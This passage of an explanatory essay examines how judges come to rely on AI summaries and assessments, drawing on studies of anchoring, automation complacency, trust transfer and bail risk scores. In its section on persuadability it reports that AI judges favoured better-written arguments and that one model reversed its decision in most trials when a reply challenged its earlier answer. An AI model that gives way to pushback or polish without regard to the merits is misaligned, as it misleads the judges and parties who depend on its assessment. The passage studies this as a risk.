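| People | No | 4.54 | 5.38 |
| People | Yes | 4.00 | 5.77 |
| GPT-4o | No | 3.54 | 4.77 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 4.24 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 4.79 | 5.02 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 4.75 | 5.35 |

Wojciechowski and colleagues found that people thought a defendant more likely to be guilty when they read the incriminating half of the evidence last. They found no sign that judges were less susceptible than lay people. The effect of the order roughly doubled when participants gave a provisional rating. This could matter to a judge who forms a first view from a summary before she reads the evidence, although nobody in the experiment read a summary first.

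The gap was much smaller for GPT-5.2 than for the older GPT-4o. When Bessis and colleagues told GPT-4o to reason carefully, its gap narrowed only slightly.

A judge won't necessarily favour whichever side a summary puts last. Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, tested 159 people online with a case loosely based on a real murder trial. Those who gave a judgement after every piece of evidence put the probability of guilt at 67% when the prosecution's evidence came last and 48% when it came first. Those who judged only after reading each side's whole set of evidence showed no reliable difference. Some older studies found that the earliest evidence had the most influence.

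A more consistent finding, from Pennington and Hastie's work on jurors, is that people reach firmer conclusions when the evidence is presented as a story. Witness statements rarely form a story, because each witness saw only part of what happened. Both café summaries turn the statements into one. The second begins with the cancelled order, so the roofer's offer of a single layer sounds like he was trying to justify something he had already decided to do. A chronology turns a whole case into a story, and the added clarity may make a judge more confident than the evidence warrants.

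### The pull of a first answer

Anchoring is easiest to demonstrate with numbers. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) described a serious injury to 167 American federal magistrate judges and asked how much they would award in damages. Some of the judges first ruled on a request to dismiss the case, which argued that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that kind of case in federal court. The request was plainly hopeless given the injuries, but the judges who had considered it awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 among the others.

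In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), 52 German legal professionals, most of them junior lawyers, read about a shoplifter and then rolled a pair of dice to determine the prosecutor's demand in months, so everybody knew the number was meaningless. The researchers had loaded the dice to total either three or nine. Participants who rolled three chose an average sentence of about 5.3 months on probation, and those who rolled nine chose about 7.8 months.

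Later work supports the general effect. *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* (Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman) cites a 2021 experiment by Spamann and colleagues with judges and students, in which an arbitrary sentencing figure had at least as much influence as precedent. Because that experiment had a different design, it does not confirm the size of the effect in the dice study, which tested two small groups.

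None of these anchors came from AI, but Nielsen and colleagues suggest that a judge who asked ChatGPT about a sentence could become anchored to its figure, and that probably nobody would find out. A chat window normally shows one answer, though the model might give a different one if the judge asked again. The danger seems real for damages and sentences, where a judge has to choose a number within a wide range.

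It is less clear how far the experiments apply to a list of issues, because an issue is not a quantity that a judge can adjust up or down. The nearest evidence is a study by Carlson and Russo, reviewed by Wojciechowski and colleagues, in which people who had already formed a tentative verdict interpreted the same evidence in a way that fitted it. If a judge adopts the tool's view of the first issue as her own tentative view, she may read the apprentice's statement as support for it.

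Asking a second AI model for a list of issues might not help much. Slaw's *Resisting the Echo Chamber*, a column in a Canadian legal magazine, discusses research that found essays by different models converged on a smaller set of arguments than people's essays did. If the same is true of lists of issues, two models could both list the three obvious questions in the café case and miss the owner's single line about a warning.

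### Which side argues better

An AI tool that assesses the arguments may also be swayed by how well each side is argued. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested this on 15 appeal cases from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. They chose cases in which the real judges had disagreed, so that neither answer was plainly wrong. Four AI models of differing ability wrote arguments for both sides. The researchers paired the arguments at random and had 20 AI "judges", some of which were the same model with different settings, decide the cases in 24,000 trials.

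Each advocate was assigned to a side at random, so an AI judge unaffected by the quality of the advocacy would have sided with each advocate about half the time. Instead, the stronger advocate in a pair typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

The merits still seemed to influence the AI judges. Most of them clearly preferred one party in more than half of the cases, whoever was arguing. A better argument should also win sometimes, and part of the effect came from legal substance. When an advocate model argued against itself, the version that had seen the real lawyers' arguments won more often in all eight match-ups, though mostly by small margins. Suttle (2026) notes in *Judge Dread?* that he did not test human judges and does not know whether they would be any harder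 to sway.

The effect of order is harder to defend. Suttle and Lillis reran some of the trials with the parties and their arguments in reverse order, which changed the winner in 11% to 58% of them, depending on the model. The highest rate came from a small model with minimal reasoning, while the large commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ranged from 11% to 18%. Some of this is ordinary inconsistency, since the models occasionally changed their answers even when they saw no arguments. Newer models may well be more consistent.

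A judge might try to test the tool's assessment by arguing against it. With one setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 55% of trials when the opposing argument came as a reply to its own answer, but in only 11% when it saw the same argument without its earlier answer. A judge who objects and gets the tool to agree may therefore have learned little about the case.

These results lend some support to Judge Rodriguez's suspicion that his AI draft adopted the plaintiffs' legal test because they had filed more briefs, although the researchers compared stronger and weaker advocates, not the number of briefs. They also raise a question of fairness. If a tool passes on the advantage of the better-written submission in an apparently neutral assessment, the party who can afford better advocacy benefits twice, once when the judge reads the submission and again when she reads the assessment.

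### Can the parties correct it?

Human summaries have all these faults too, and lawyers select and frame facts as part of their job. The roofer's lawyer would write something like the first café summary, and the owner's lawyer something like the second. Courts accept this because each side can read and answer what the other has written, and the judge knows which side wrote each document.

A judge may trust an AI summary more than she would trust an advocate, because the summary represents no party. If it is made for her alone, neither side can answer it. Suttle and Lillis quote the legal scholar Cane's account of a fair hearing, which includes the right to a decision based only on material that the parties could see and answer. A summary is not evidence, and judges have always made private notes, but a judge who reads the summary instead of the submissions is relying on a text that neither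 party has had a chance to challenge.

The same is true of a law clerk's private memo, so the problem predates AI. But AI may make it more common, because a judge can have every document in every case summarised at almost no cost.

Cain, Spence, Mazzone and Phillips (2025), in *Mealey's International Arbitration Report*, discuss a tool that the American Arbitration Association gives arbitrators for summarising the parties' submissions. They argue that the parties have a right to a decision based on what they actually submitted, and that an arbitrator should use a summary only as a starting point. They also advise lawyers to run their own submissions through an AI tool to see whether the summary picks up the points that help their client.

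Lawyers can sensibly test how an AI tool summarises their submissions, but the test is limited. The arbitrator may use a different tool or ask it a different question, and a lawyer who tests only her own submission won't see how a summary of the whole file presents it alongside her opponent's. Cain and colleagues wonder whether everybody's time would be better spent if the parties wrote a good executive summary themselves. Each side could at least read and answer the other's summary.

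Opposing lawyers are good at catching invented cases, as the withdrawn American rulings showed, but when a summary leaves out a fact, they have nothing to look up. They may also be using AI to read the file. According to R Street Institute's *Due Processing*, a district attorney's office in Texas uses it to summarise documents, and the public defender's office in Los Angeles County uses it to extract information from police reports. If both sides and the judge relied on similar tools, all three might miss the same fact, though neither office's use of AI shows that this has happened.

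Parties who never see an AI summary can still correct it if its effects become apparent before the judge decides. At a hearing, the judge might say that she sees three issues, and the owner could reply that there is a fourth. In a case decided on paper, the parties may not get that chance. If the judge first discloses her use of AI in the ruling, they learn of it too late to influence that decision.

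By then the owner could at least point out that the ruling never deals with the warning. She would have more trouble with the cancelled order, because if the ruling says she raised no objection and doesn't mention 27 February, she cannot tell whether the judge thought the date unimportant or never knew about it.

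## Why do people check a reliable tool less and less?

People check a reliable tool less because checking takes time and usually finds nothing. This can be a sensible response to a good record, but they may then not notice when the tool gets worse or when they start using it for something harder. Psychologists have described several mechanisms that could turn this habit into AI creep. Most of the relevant experiments last a single session, so they can show how much people defer to a tool that day but not whether their deference grows over months.

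### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency develops through repeated use, because it is a response to a tool's record, whereas automation bias can appear the first time someone uses a tool. The café judge was complacent when she did not check the summary of the apprentice's statement after finding two other summaries good. She would have shown automation bias if she had read "around the start of March" in his statement but still written down 1 March because the chronology gave that date.

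Both ideas are older than language models. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that researchers had long since documented automation bias in aviation and other fields. They cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which explains complacency and bias together in terms of attention, and a 2012 systematic review by Goddard and colleagues, which covers medicine. An explanation based on attention would fit a judge with four other trials that month, since she can give one of them the attention she saves on a summary.

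Laux and Ruschemeier consider automation bias hard to combat because technical, psychological, social and normative factors can all contribute to it. They also quote a European Parliament opinion that came close to describing AI creep. It warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement, which can "elevate the level of autonomy of AI beyond the supporting role" its designers intended. The opinion attributed this claim to experiments but named none in that passage. The recitals of the final Act omit the warning.

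### When checking stops paying

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how a careful person could conclude that checking isn't worth the time. Suppose checking a summary against the original takes the judge 20 minutes and catches any serious error. An error she misses adds 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours, of further hearings and corrections. If a fraction *p* of the summaries contain a serious error, skipping a check adds 1,200*p* minutes of later work on average. Checking therefore saves time only while *p* is greater than 20/1,200, or 1 in 60.

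The judge doesn't know *p*, so she must estimate it from experience. Suppose she starts with a uniform prior, considering every error rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. The probability of *n* summaries in a row without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If she weights each possible error rate by that probability and takes the average, the expected rate is 1/(*n* + 2). She would get the same result by adding two imaginary summaries, one good and one bad, to the *n* real ones and calculating the share that are bad.

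| Summaries checked, no error noticed | Expected error rate | Expected cost of skipping the next check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 600 minutes |
| 10 | 1 in 12 | 100 minutes |
| 28 | 1 in 30 | 40 minutes |
| 58 | 1 in 60 | 20 minutes |
| 98 | 1 in 100 | 12 minutes |

After 58 clean summaries, the expected benefit of checking the next one only equals the effort of checking it, and after that the benefit is smaller. At ten summaries a month, the judge would reach this point in about six months. If a missed error did ten times as much harm, she would need 598 clean summaries to reach it, so higher stakes would delay the point at which she stops checking but not remove it. She could stop without being lazy or taking her duty less seriously than she did at the start.

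Her record of clean summaries is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because she counts every error she misses as a success. Suppose the tool leaves out an important fact in 1 summary in 20, three times the rate at which checking is worthwhile, and she catches only a fifth of these omissions. She would then notice an error about once in 100 summaries, and would have a 56% chance of noticing none in 58.

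Such a weak check saves her only 12 minutes on average, so she would be right to stop doing it. But she would stop because she thought the summaries were sound, when each one carried an expected loss of 60 minutes. A check that caught every error would be worth doing even if it took 40 minutes.

The model also leaves out that she stops gathering evidence when she stops checking. If the supplier changes the system, or the next case depends on the kind of qualification that summaries tend to lose, she has no new checks that could reveal the problem. She may even count unchecked summaries as successes, because forty that caused no visible trouble feel much like forty good ones. Each check can catch an error in one summary and also gives her evidence about how reliable later ones will be. If she took that into account, she would continue to make some checks after the 58th.

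### From summaries to the merits

The judge's record with the tool covers only summaries, so it is little help in judging whether the tool can weigh a roofer's evidence against a café owner's. AI creep depends on her relying on that record anyway. Learned trust is the trust people acquire through repeated use of a tool, as distinct from a general willingness to trust machines. Researchers have begun to test whether it carries over from one task to another.

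In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 American adults use one simulated AI assistant for three tasks in random order. The tasks were finding grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures, with ten rounds of each. The researchers set the assistant's accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

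Participants carried some of their belief in the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. Those whose belief was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with a belief three to four points higher. Participants who thought the AI was more accurate also let it answer more often.

In the model, the judge's expected accuracy for summaries rises from 50% to about 98%. If the same ratio held for her, then when she first asked the tool to assess the arguments, she would expect its accuracy to be 14 to 19 percentage points higher than if she had learned nothing about it. This extrapolates a long way from an experiment on grammar and holidays, but it gives an idea of the size of the effect.

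Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational benchmark, which seems too strict. A system that does one thing well may be a better system in general, so some carry-over is reasonable, but it is hard to know how much. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) looked at how well people predict from one answer whether the person or model that gave it will answer another question correctly. On a small set of chemistry and logic questions, people's confidence in these predictions was less clearly related to actual performance when the answers came from a language model than when they came from a person. A judge who has worked with many clerks may have learned what a good summary implies about a clerk's legal judgement, but the same inference may mislead her about a language model.

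The experiment by Biswas and colleagues leaves open the most important question, which is whether reliance spreads from routine tasks to demanding ones. Its three tasks differed in kind and did not progress from routine to demanding. The assistant performed worst on grammar, which many people would consider the most routine of the three.

*Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018) compared easy and hard tasks, and its results count against the simplest account of creep. The 32 participants first sorted tasks by difficulty. They then watched either a robot doing household jobs or a simulated self-driving car parking and navigating. Each person saw two demonstrations, both successes or both failures, and rated on a seven-point scale how far they trusted the machine to do other tasks.

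People who had seen the machine succeed at a difficult task also trusted it with easier ones, but they did not extend the same trust to harder tasks after seeing it succeed at easy ones. In the driving experiment, after successful demonstrations, participants' trust in the machine for an easier task differed from their trust in it for the task they had watched by 1.25 points on average, compared with 2.43 points for a harder task. A judge who reasoned like these participants would not conclude from good summaries that the tool could assess arguments.

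The study is small, each person saw only two demonstrations, and the researchers measured what people said about trust, not what they handed over. It also found that trust carried over much better between similar tasks, which supports the case for creep. In the household experiment, ratings for a task of the same type as the one demonstrated differed by 0.28 points, compared with 1.78 for a different type.

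The café judge moves gradually from relying on AI for summaries to relying on it for the merits. If each of her five steps feels similar to the last, she could come to trust it on the merits even though she would not have done so if she had gone there directly from summaries. Neither experiment tested a sequence like that.

The effect of difficulty in the robot study depended on how hard participants thought the task was. Most people can see that driving through a busy junction is harder than parking in an empty lot. It is less obvious that assessing two arguments is harder for a language model than condensing nine statements, since both requests take a line to type and produce a page of confident-sounding prose within seconds. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) argues that persuasive, human-like output encourages lawyers to over-rely on legal AI. The paper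 offers no experiment, but its argument would explain why a judge might not notice when the work becomes harder for the model.

People sometimes trust the same tool more for some tasks than for others. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used one AI agent for five tasks. They trusted it least when it drafted an email, and their average rating for wanting to approve its actions first was 4.65 for that task, compared with 2.50 to 2.85 for three advisory or low-stakes tasks. The study attributes the difference to discomfort with an action they could not undo.

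For a judge, issuing a ruling is like sending the email, and she would presumably want to approve it too. But the tool's list of issues and its assessment of the arguments are advice, which the students supervised least. If judges behave like the students, they will be most careful at the end, after the tool has already influenced what they think.

### Offloading and surrender

In cognitive offloading, the person keeps control of the problem. Someone who uses a calculator to add up a repair bill still decides which repairs to include. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) contrasts this with "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, as if it were their own, which is very close to deference. The same tool can be used in either way. A judge could use an AI's list of issues to test her own list or to avoid making one.

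Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, tested the idea in three experiments using puzzles in which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants answered seven questions, and those with access to AI were free to consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

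In the first experiment, 359 people took part in a laboratory, 121 of them without AI. Those who had the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed it 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. In the third experiment, 450 people took part online. Some of them received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. The percentages of correct answers were as follows, whether or not people with access to the chatbot had consulted it:

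| Experiment | Without AI | AI gives right answer | AI gives wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong advice, from 20% to 42%. But people given both still did about 19 percentage points worse when the AI was wrong than they did without AI. That gap was larger than the 12 points in the group without payment and feedback, although the unaided figures in this experiment come from just one question per person.

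Across all three of their experiments, with 1,372 participants, Shaw and Nave found that when people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73% of the time. They rejected it and answered correctly 20% of the time, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly the other 7%.

The 73% probably overstates how much the AI changed people's minds. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of by themselves, and without any AI more than half of the answers in the first experiment were wrong. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 points across all questions, and people consulted the chatbot on about 53% of them. If the advice affected only those who consulted it, it turned a right answer into a wrong one in roughly 27 of every 100 consultations. That is a large effect, but it is about a third of the 80 in 100 times that people gave the same wrong answer as the chatbot.

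The word "surrender" also overstates what the experiments measured. Shaw and Nave inferred surrender from each person's answer, so somebody who thought over the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would count as surrendering, just like somebody who copied the answer without reading the explanation. The distinction matters for judges because the café judge thought over the tool's assessment before she agreed with it.

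In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot were more confident in their answers than people without it (77% compared with 65%), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Their confidence did not reliably fall as they saw more wrong answers. Without feedback, they had little way to learn that the tool was unreliable, and the judge's record of 58 clean summaries has the same weakness.

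Shaw and Nave acknowledge that their experiments did not follow anyone over repeated use, so the results don't show whether trust grows or fades with experience. The participants were solving short puzzles with one correct answer, and nobody's home or business depended on the result. Still, the high rate of deference within one session suggests that creep may work differently. If people defer to AI readily from the start, a judge may not need months of good summaries to become deferential. Instead, she would use the tool for more tasks over time.

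AI may also discourage people from leaving a question open. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who received AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they had a reason to be accurate. The study used questions that the AI almost always got wrong, so it is unclear how far the result applies to a tool that is usually right. In the café case, "I don't know" was the correct answer when asked which day the conversation took place, and it might have changed the judge's view of the first issue.

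Evidence from longer use comes mainly from students. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced the time students spent on maths problems and how much they retained. It interprets this as surrender, because calculators and search engines had brought no similar decline. Students are still learning the skill, though, whereas a judge has had years of practice before using a chatbot.

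*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) collected accounts from software engineering students who felt they had given up their judgement over what the AI was doing. Some described an emotional toll, which the study links to a sense of disconnection from their work. None of this appeared in the answers to its multiple-choice survey questions. It emerged only when students wrote or talked about their experience in their own words. Standard questions may be too blunt, or the experience may have been less common than the most vivid accounts suggest. If the questions are at fault, a survey that asks judges to tick the tasks they use AI for would probably miss the experience too.

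### When others share the work

In a real court, clerks and colleagues may handle the same documents as the judge, and each can assume that someone else has checked them. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. The classic experiments staged emergencies and found that people were less likely to help when they thought others were present. Those experiments were single sessions, mostly among strangers, so applying their findings to a summary that passes from a clerk to a judge is conjecture.

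The two American rulings that judges withdrew in 2025 do not show whether reviewers check less when they rely on one another, because by the judges' accounts the drafts skipped review. The second reviewer Judge Wingate has added should catch more errors if that clerk checks each draft as if no one else had than if the two clerks rely on each other. A tool's notice that it has verified its own citations could reduce checking in the same way as a colleague's reassurance.

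Small departures from good practice can also become normal, a process sociologists call the normalisation of deviance. A well-known example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. NASA had seen damage to the seals in its booster rockets on earlier flights and came to accept it, partly because those shuttles had returned safely. In 1986 a seal failed and Challenger broke apart. Unlike the laboratory experiments, this case shows a change over years of repeated decisions, but it covers only one organisation and doesn't show how often the same thing happens elsewhere.

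The same thing could happen to a judge if she skips a check in a busy week and nothing goes wrong. By the summer, skipping it may be routine in her chambers, and a clerk who joins in the autumn will learn that as the proper method. Once the lower standard has become normal, perhaps nobody in chambers knows there was a higher one, whereas in the checking model the judge would at least remember that she used to check and why she stopped.

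### What makes people more careful

People also abandon tools that work. Shaw and Nave cite a 2015 finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. This algorithm aversion can lead people to reject an algorithm that outperforms them. Biswas and colleagues describe a study by Richardson and others in which poor performance by one algorithm also made people less willing to use unrelated ones. A judge who found an invented case in an AI answer might give up AI summaries as well.

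The evidence on aversion is mixed. Shaw and Nave also cite research in which people often preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's in structured tasks. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants adjusted their beliefs after both successes and failures, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. Judges who learned that slowly would take longer than 58 summaries to stop checking, and would also take longer to start checking again when the tool began to fail.

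People become averse to a tool when they see its errors. An invented case is embarrassing enough for a judge to remember, but a judge who never notices an omission has no reason to trust the tool less. Judges could therefore become very wary of false citations while continuing to trust summaries that leave things out.

Having more time also helps people correct an AI's mistakes, at least on puzzles. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, a limit of 30 seconds per question reduced accuracy with and without AI. It did not clearly make people more likely to follow wrong advice, which they did about 72% of the time with the limit and 75% without it. But when people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one only about 6% of the time with the limit, compared with roughly 18% without it. The researchers counted running out of time as a wrong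 answer, which accounts for some of the effect. The result suggests that telling judges in a court with a backlog to be sceptical will achieve little if they have no time to work out the answer themselves.

Some people are less swayed by AI than others. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test or enjoyed demanding thought were less affected by wrong advice, while those who trusted AI more were more affected. Biswas and colleagues found that participants who felt confident in their own ability relied on the AI less, even when they thought it equally accurate. An experienced judge may have that confidence, but it isn't the same as expertise, and it could also make her surer of a view she formed after reading the tool's assessment.

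Neither group of researchers tested the effect of accountability, where judges differ most from people solving puzzles online. A judge has to publish reasons, and the losing side can appeal. That ought to make her check whatever the parties are likely to dispute, such as a quotation or a date, but it gives her less reason to check for an omission that neither side could discover from the ruling. The participants were also mostly lay people, so how judges and lawyers behave when researchers test them with AI advice is a separate question.

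*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) considers the objection that its concerns are exaggerated because users will adapt to AI, just as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. It replies that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an AI agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This distinction is argued rather than measured, and it applies better to agents than to a tool that summarises a witness statement. But the comparison with search engines has a weakness even for summaries, because people learned how far to trust search results partly by opening them, whereas a judge often asks for a summary so that she doesn't have to open the statement.

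## Do judges and lawyers defer to AI when it is tested?

In the studies of real cases, judges who received AI advice mostly decided for themselves. The advice was a risk score, an estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. There is less evidence about AI that writes text, and most of it comes from law students who used a tool for a few hours.

### A trial in Wisconsin

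Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research from several disciplines, most of it American, on risk scores. They concluded that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They found the studies through targeted searches and their own knowledge of the field, so they may have missed some.

The review relies heavily on a field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, described by Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. After an arrest there, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court) or require a cash deposit. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent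 crime. A formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation.

Court staff worked out the recommendation for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so which cases came with a printout was effectively random. The judge always had the police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or record.

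The researchers analysed 1,891 cases from the first year, 948 with the printout and 943 without. Judges granted 705 signature bonds in each group, or about 74% and 75% of cases. Over the following year, 29.7% of the people in the printout group missed a court date, compared with 29.3% of the others. The figures for new crimes were 27.3% and 28.0%, and for new violent crimes 6.3% and 5.2%.

The trial's null result makes a large average effect unlikely, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest one. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that it had an 80% chance of detecting a true change of about six percentage points in the use of cash bail, missed court dates or new crimes. For violent crime, it could reliably have detected a rise from about 5% to 8%, but not a smaller one.

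An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the judges' decisions with the tool's recommendations in a slightly updated version of the same data. Their counts give these rates of cash bail:

| Tool's recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 14.9% (89 of 599) | 11.4% (70 of 613) |
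| Cash bail | 43.3% (149 of 344) | 51.6% (173 of 335) |
| All cases | 25.2% (238 of 943) | 25.6% (243 of 948) |

Judges who saw the recommendation moved towards it in both directions, and the two shifts almost cancelled out. Agreement with the tool rose from 69.9% to 75.5%, an increase of 5.6 points (standard error 2.0) that is unlikely to be due to chance. Without the tool's advice, judges would have disagreed with it in about 30 of every 100 cases, and seeing the advice removed between five and six of those disagreements.

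The judges did defer to the tool, but only to a limited extent. A high rate of agreement is poor evidence of deference, since the judges agreed with the tool 70% of the time without seeing its recommendations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi understate the tool's influence by giving 70% as the rate for judges who did see them.

The advice did not measurably change the judges' accuracy. The tool alone would have done worse than the judges, mainly because its recommendations would have required cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. Ben-Michael and colleagues present these results as an illustration of their method because the data are interim.

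### When judges override a score

When the Dane County judges saw the recommendation, they still went against it in about a quarter of cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe two observational studies in which judges often overrode risk scores.

Stevenson and Doleac studied a sentencing tool that Virginia introduced in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In judges' departures from its advice, the offender's age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences, but Black offenders tended to receive longer ones, which may reflect bias. The tool's influence also declined over time, whereas AI creep would be expected to increase it.

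Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 judges and found that some outperformed the algorithm. These judges seemed to make good use of information it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although the address was a weak predictor of trouble before trial.

Frequent overrides therefore show that judges are willing to disagree with a tool, but not that they do so in the right cases. Ignoring a good tool can also do harm. In a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, also discussed in the review, following a well-designed algorithm could have cut crime by people awaiting trial (measured mainly by missed court dates) by up to 24.7%, or the number of people jailed by up to 41.9%. But the tool in Dane County was less accurate than the judges, so their reluctance to follow it was probably sensible.

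### Why a score differs from a summary

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the findings should ease fears of automation bias. That seems reasonable for risk scores, but they excluded research on AI that produces documents, and there are several reasons to doubt that judges would treat a language model's summary the same way.

The most important difference is that a judge gets a score in addition to the case file, while a summary can replace the file. Judges in Dane County could ignore the printed score and still have the police account and the lawyers in front of them. A judge who ignores an AI summary has to do the reading it was meant to save her.

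A judge can also tell which facts a risk score leaves out. The Wisconsin tool used a few facts about age and criminal record, so a judge who had just heard about a defendant's new job knew that the score did not account for it. But a summary of nine witness statements appears to cover everything she would have read, so if it omits the roofer's cancelled order, she has no reason to look for it.

An override is hard to define when the tool produces text. The researchers could count disagreements in Wisconsin because the tool recommended one of two outcomes. In the café case, the tool's list of issues left out whether the roofer should have warned the owner, so the judge had no recommendation to reject. A study that counted only her overrides would miss the effect of that omission, which was the most important effect of the list.

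Judges seem to follow some kinds of advice closely. In a 1975 study cited in the review, judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail, but their decisions appeared to depend almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. This doesn't prove deference, because the prosecutors may have been responding to the same facts as the judges. Still, it makes it less plausible that risk scores have a weak effect simply because judges are independent-minded.

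Lay people also resist risk scores. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Shaw and Nave's chatbot, which explained its answers in prose, had a much larger effect on people solving puzzles. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but people may find a written explanation harder to resist than a number.

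### Checking debt claims in Los Angeles

The most informative test of text-producing AI on a court task is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, which covers debt claims in the Los Angeles County Superior Court. When a defendant doesn't respond to a claim, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, a win without a trial. The court sends as many as 30,000 of these requests a year to its staff, and its research attorneys spend about four minutes checking each one against more than a dozen requirements.

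People already make mistakes at that pace. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the creditor's request, and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether. Of the 188, 92 came from a sample of all requests for default judgment, not just those granted. Six of the 92 had defects this serious, but the court had rejected none of them on the grounds the researchers examined. A tool could improve on this even if people trusted it a little too much.

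The tool, built on GPT-4.1, finds the relevant pages of the file, extracts quotations and tables, and confirms that they appear on those pages. It then states whether a requirement is satisfied, with a short explanation and links to the passages. One requirement, for example, is that the creditor sued within four years of the last payment and gave evidence of the date.

The researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them the tool. Each student reviewed 12 cases with up to ten minutes per case, and both groups used the same checklist. The researchers compared the students' answers with the majority view of three trained reviewers. The percentages of correct answers were:

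| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof of agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amount requested matches the claim | 90% | 93% | 91% |

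On average, students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than students without it and took about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. They were slightly more accurate than the AI alone, though that difference could be due to chance. If they had accepted every recommendation, their accuracy would have matched the AI's exactly, so they evidently made some decisions themselves.

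The study defines over-reliance more carefully than many experiments do. It counted only cases where a student accepted a wrong recommendation about a requirement that an unaided student had judged correctly. This leaves out mistakes that people would probably have made anyway. Such mistakes inflated the 73% figure in Shaw and Nave's experiments. The researchers found a few cases of over-reliance across the requirements, but the students caught most of the AI's mistakes. They gained more from following right advice than they lost from following wrong advice.

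The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how students did with right and wrong advice. Each group made 204 case reviews with seven requirements each, for a total of 1,428 answers. The AI was wrong on about 104 of these, and the students who used it gave about 90 wrong answers. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, so fewer than 52 of their errors came from accepting bad advice. The other errors, at least 38, must have come when the AI was right, which means the students were between 93% and 97% accurate in those cases. Some of these errors may have come from running out of time, because the website marked unfinished requirements as satisfied.

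The tool helped more with some defects than others. Eighteen requests were for more than the original claim allowed, and students found 11 of these without AI and 17 with it. But six cases had a gap in the evidence of who owned the debt, and students missed three of them both with and without the tool. These numbers are small, but a missed defect matters a great deal because there is usually no opponent to point it out. Only 6% of defendants in debt cases in this court respond.

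The results are encouraging for narrow factual questions, where the tool showed its evidence and a student could check a payment date by opening one page. A similar tool could have shown the café judge that no witness gave the date 1 March, but it would have helped much less in deciding whether to believe the roofer or the owner.

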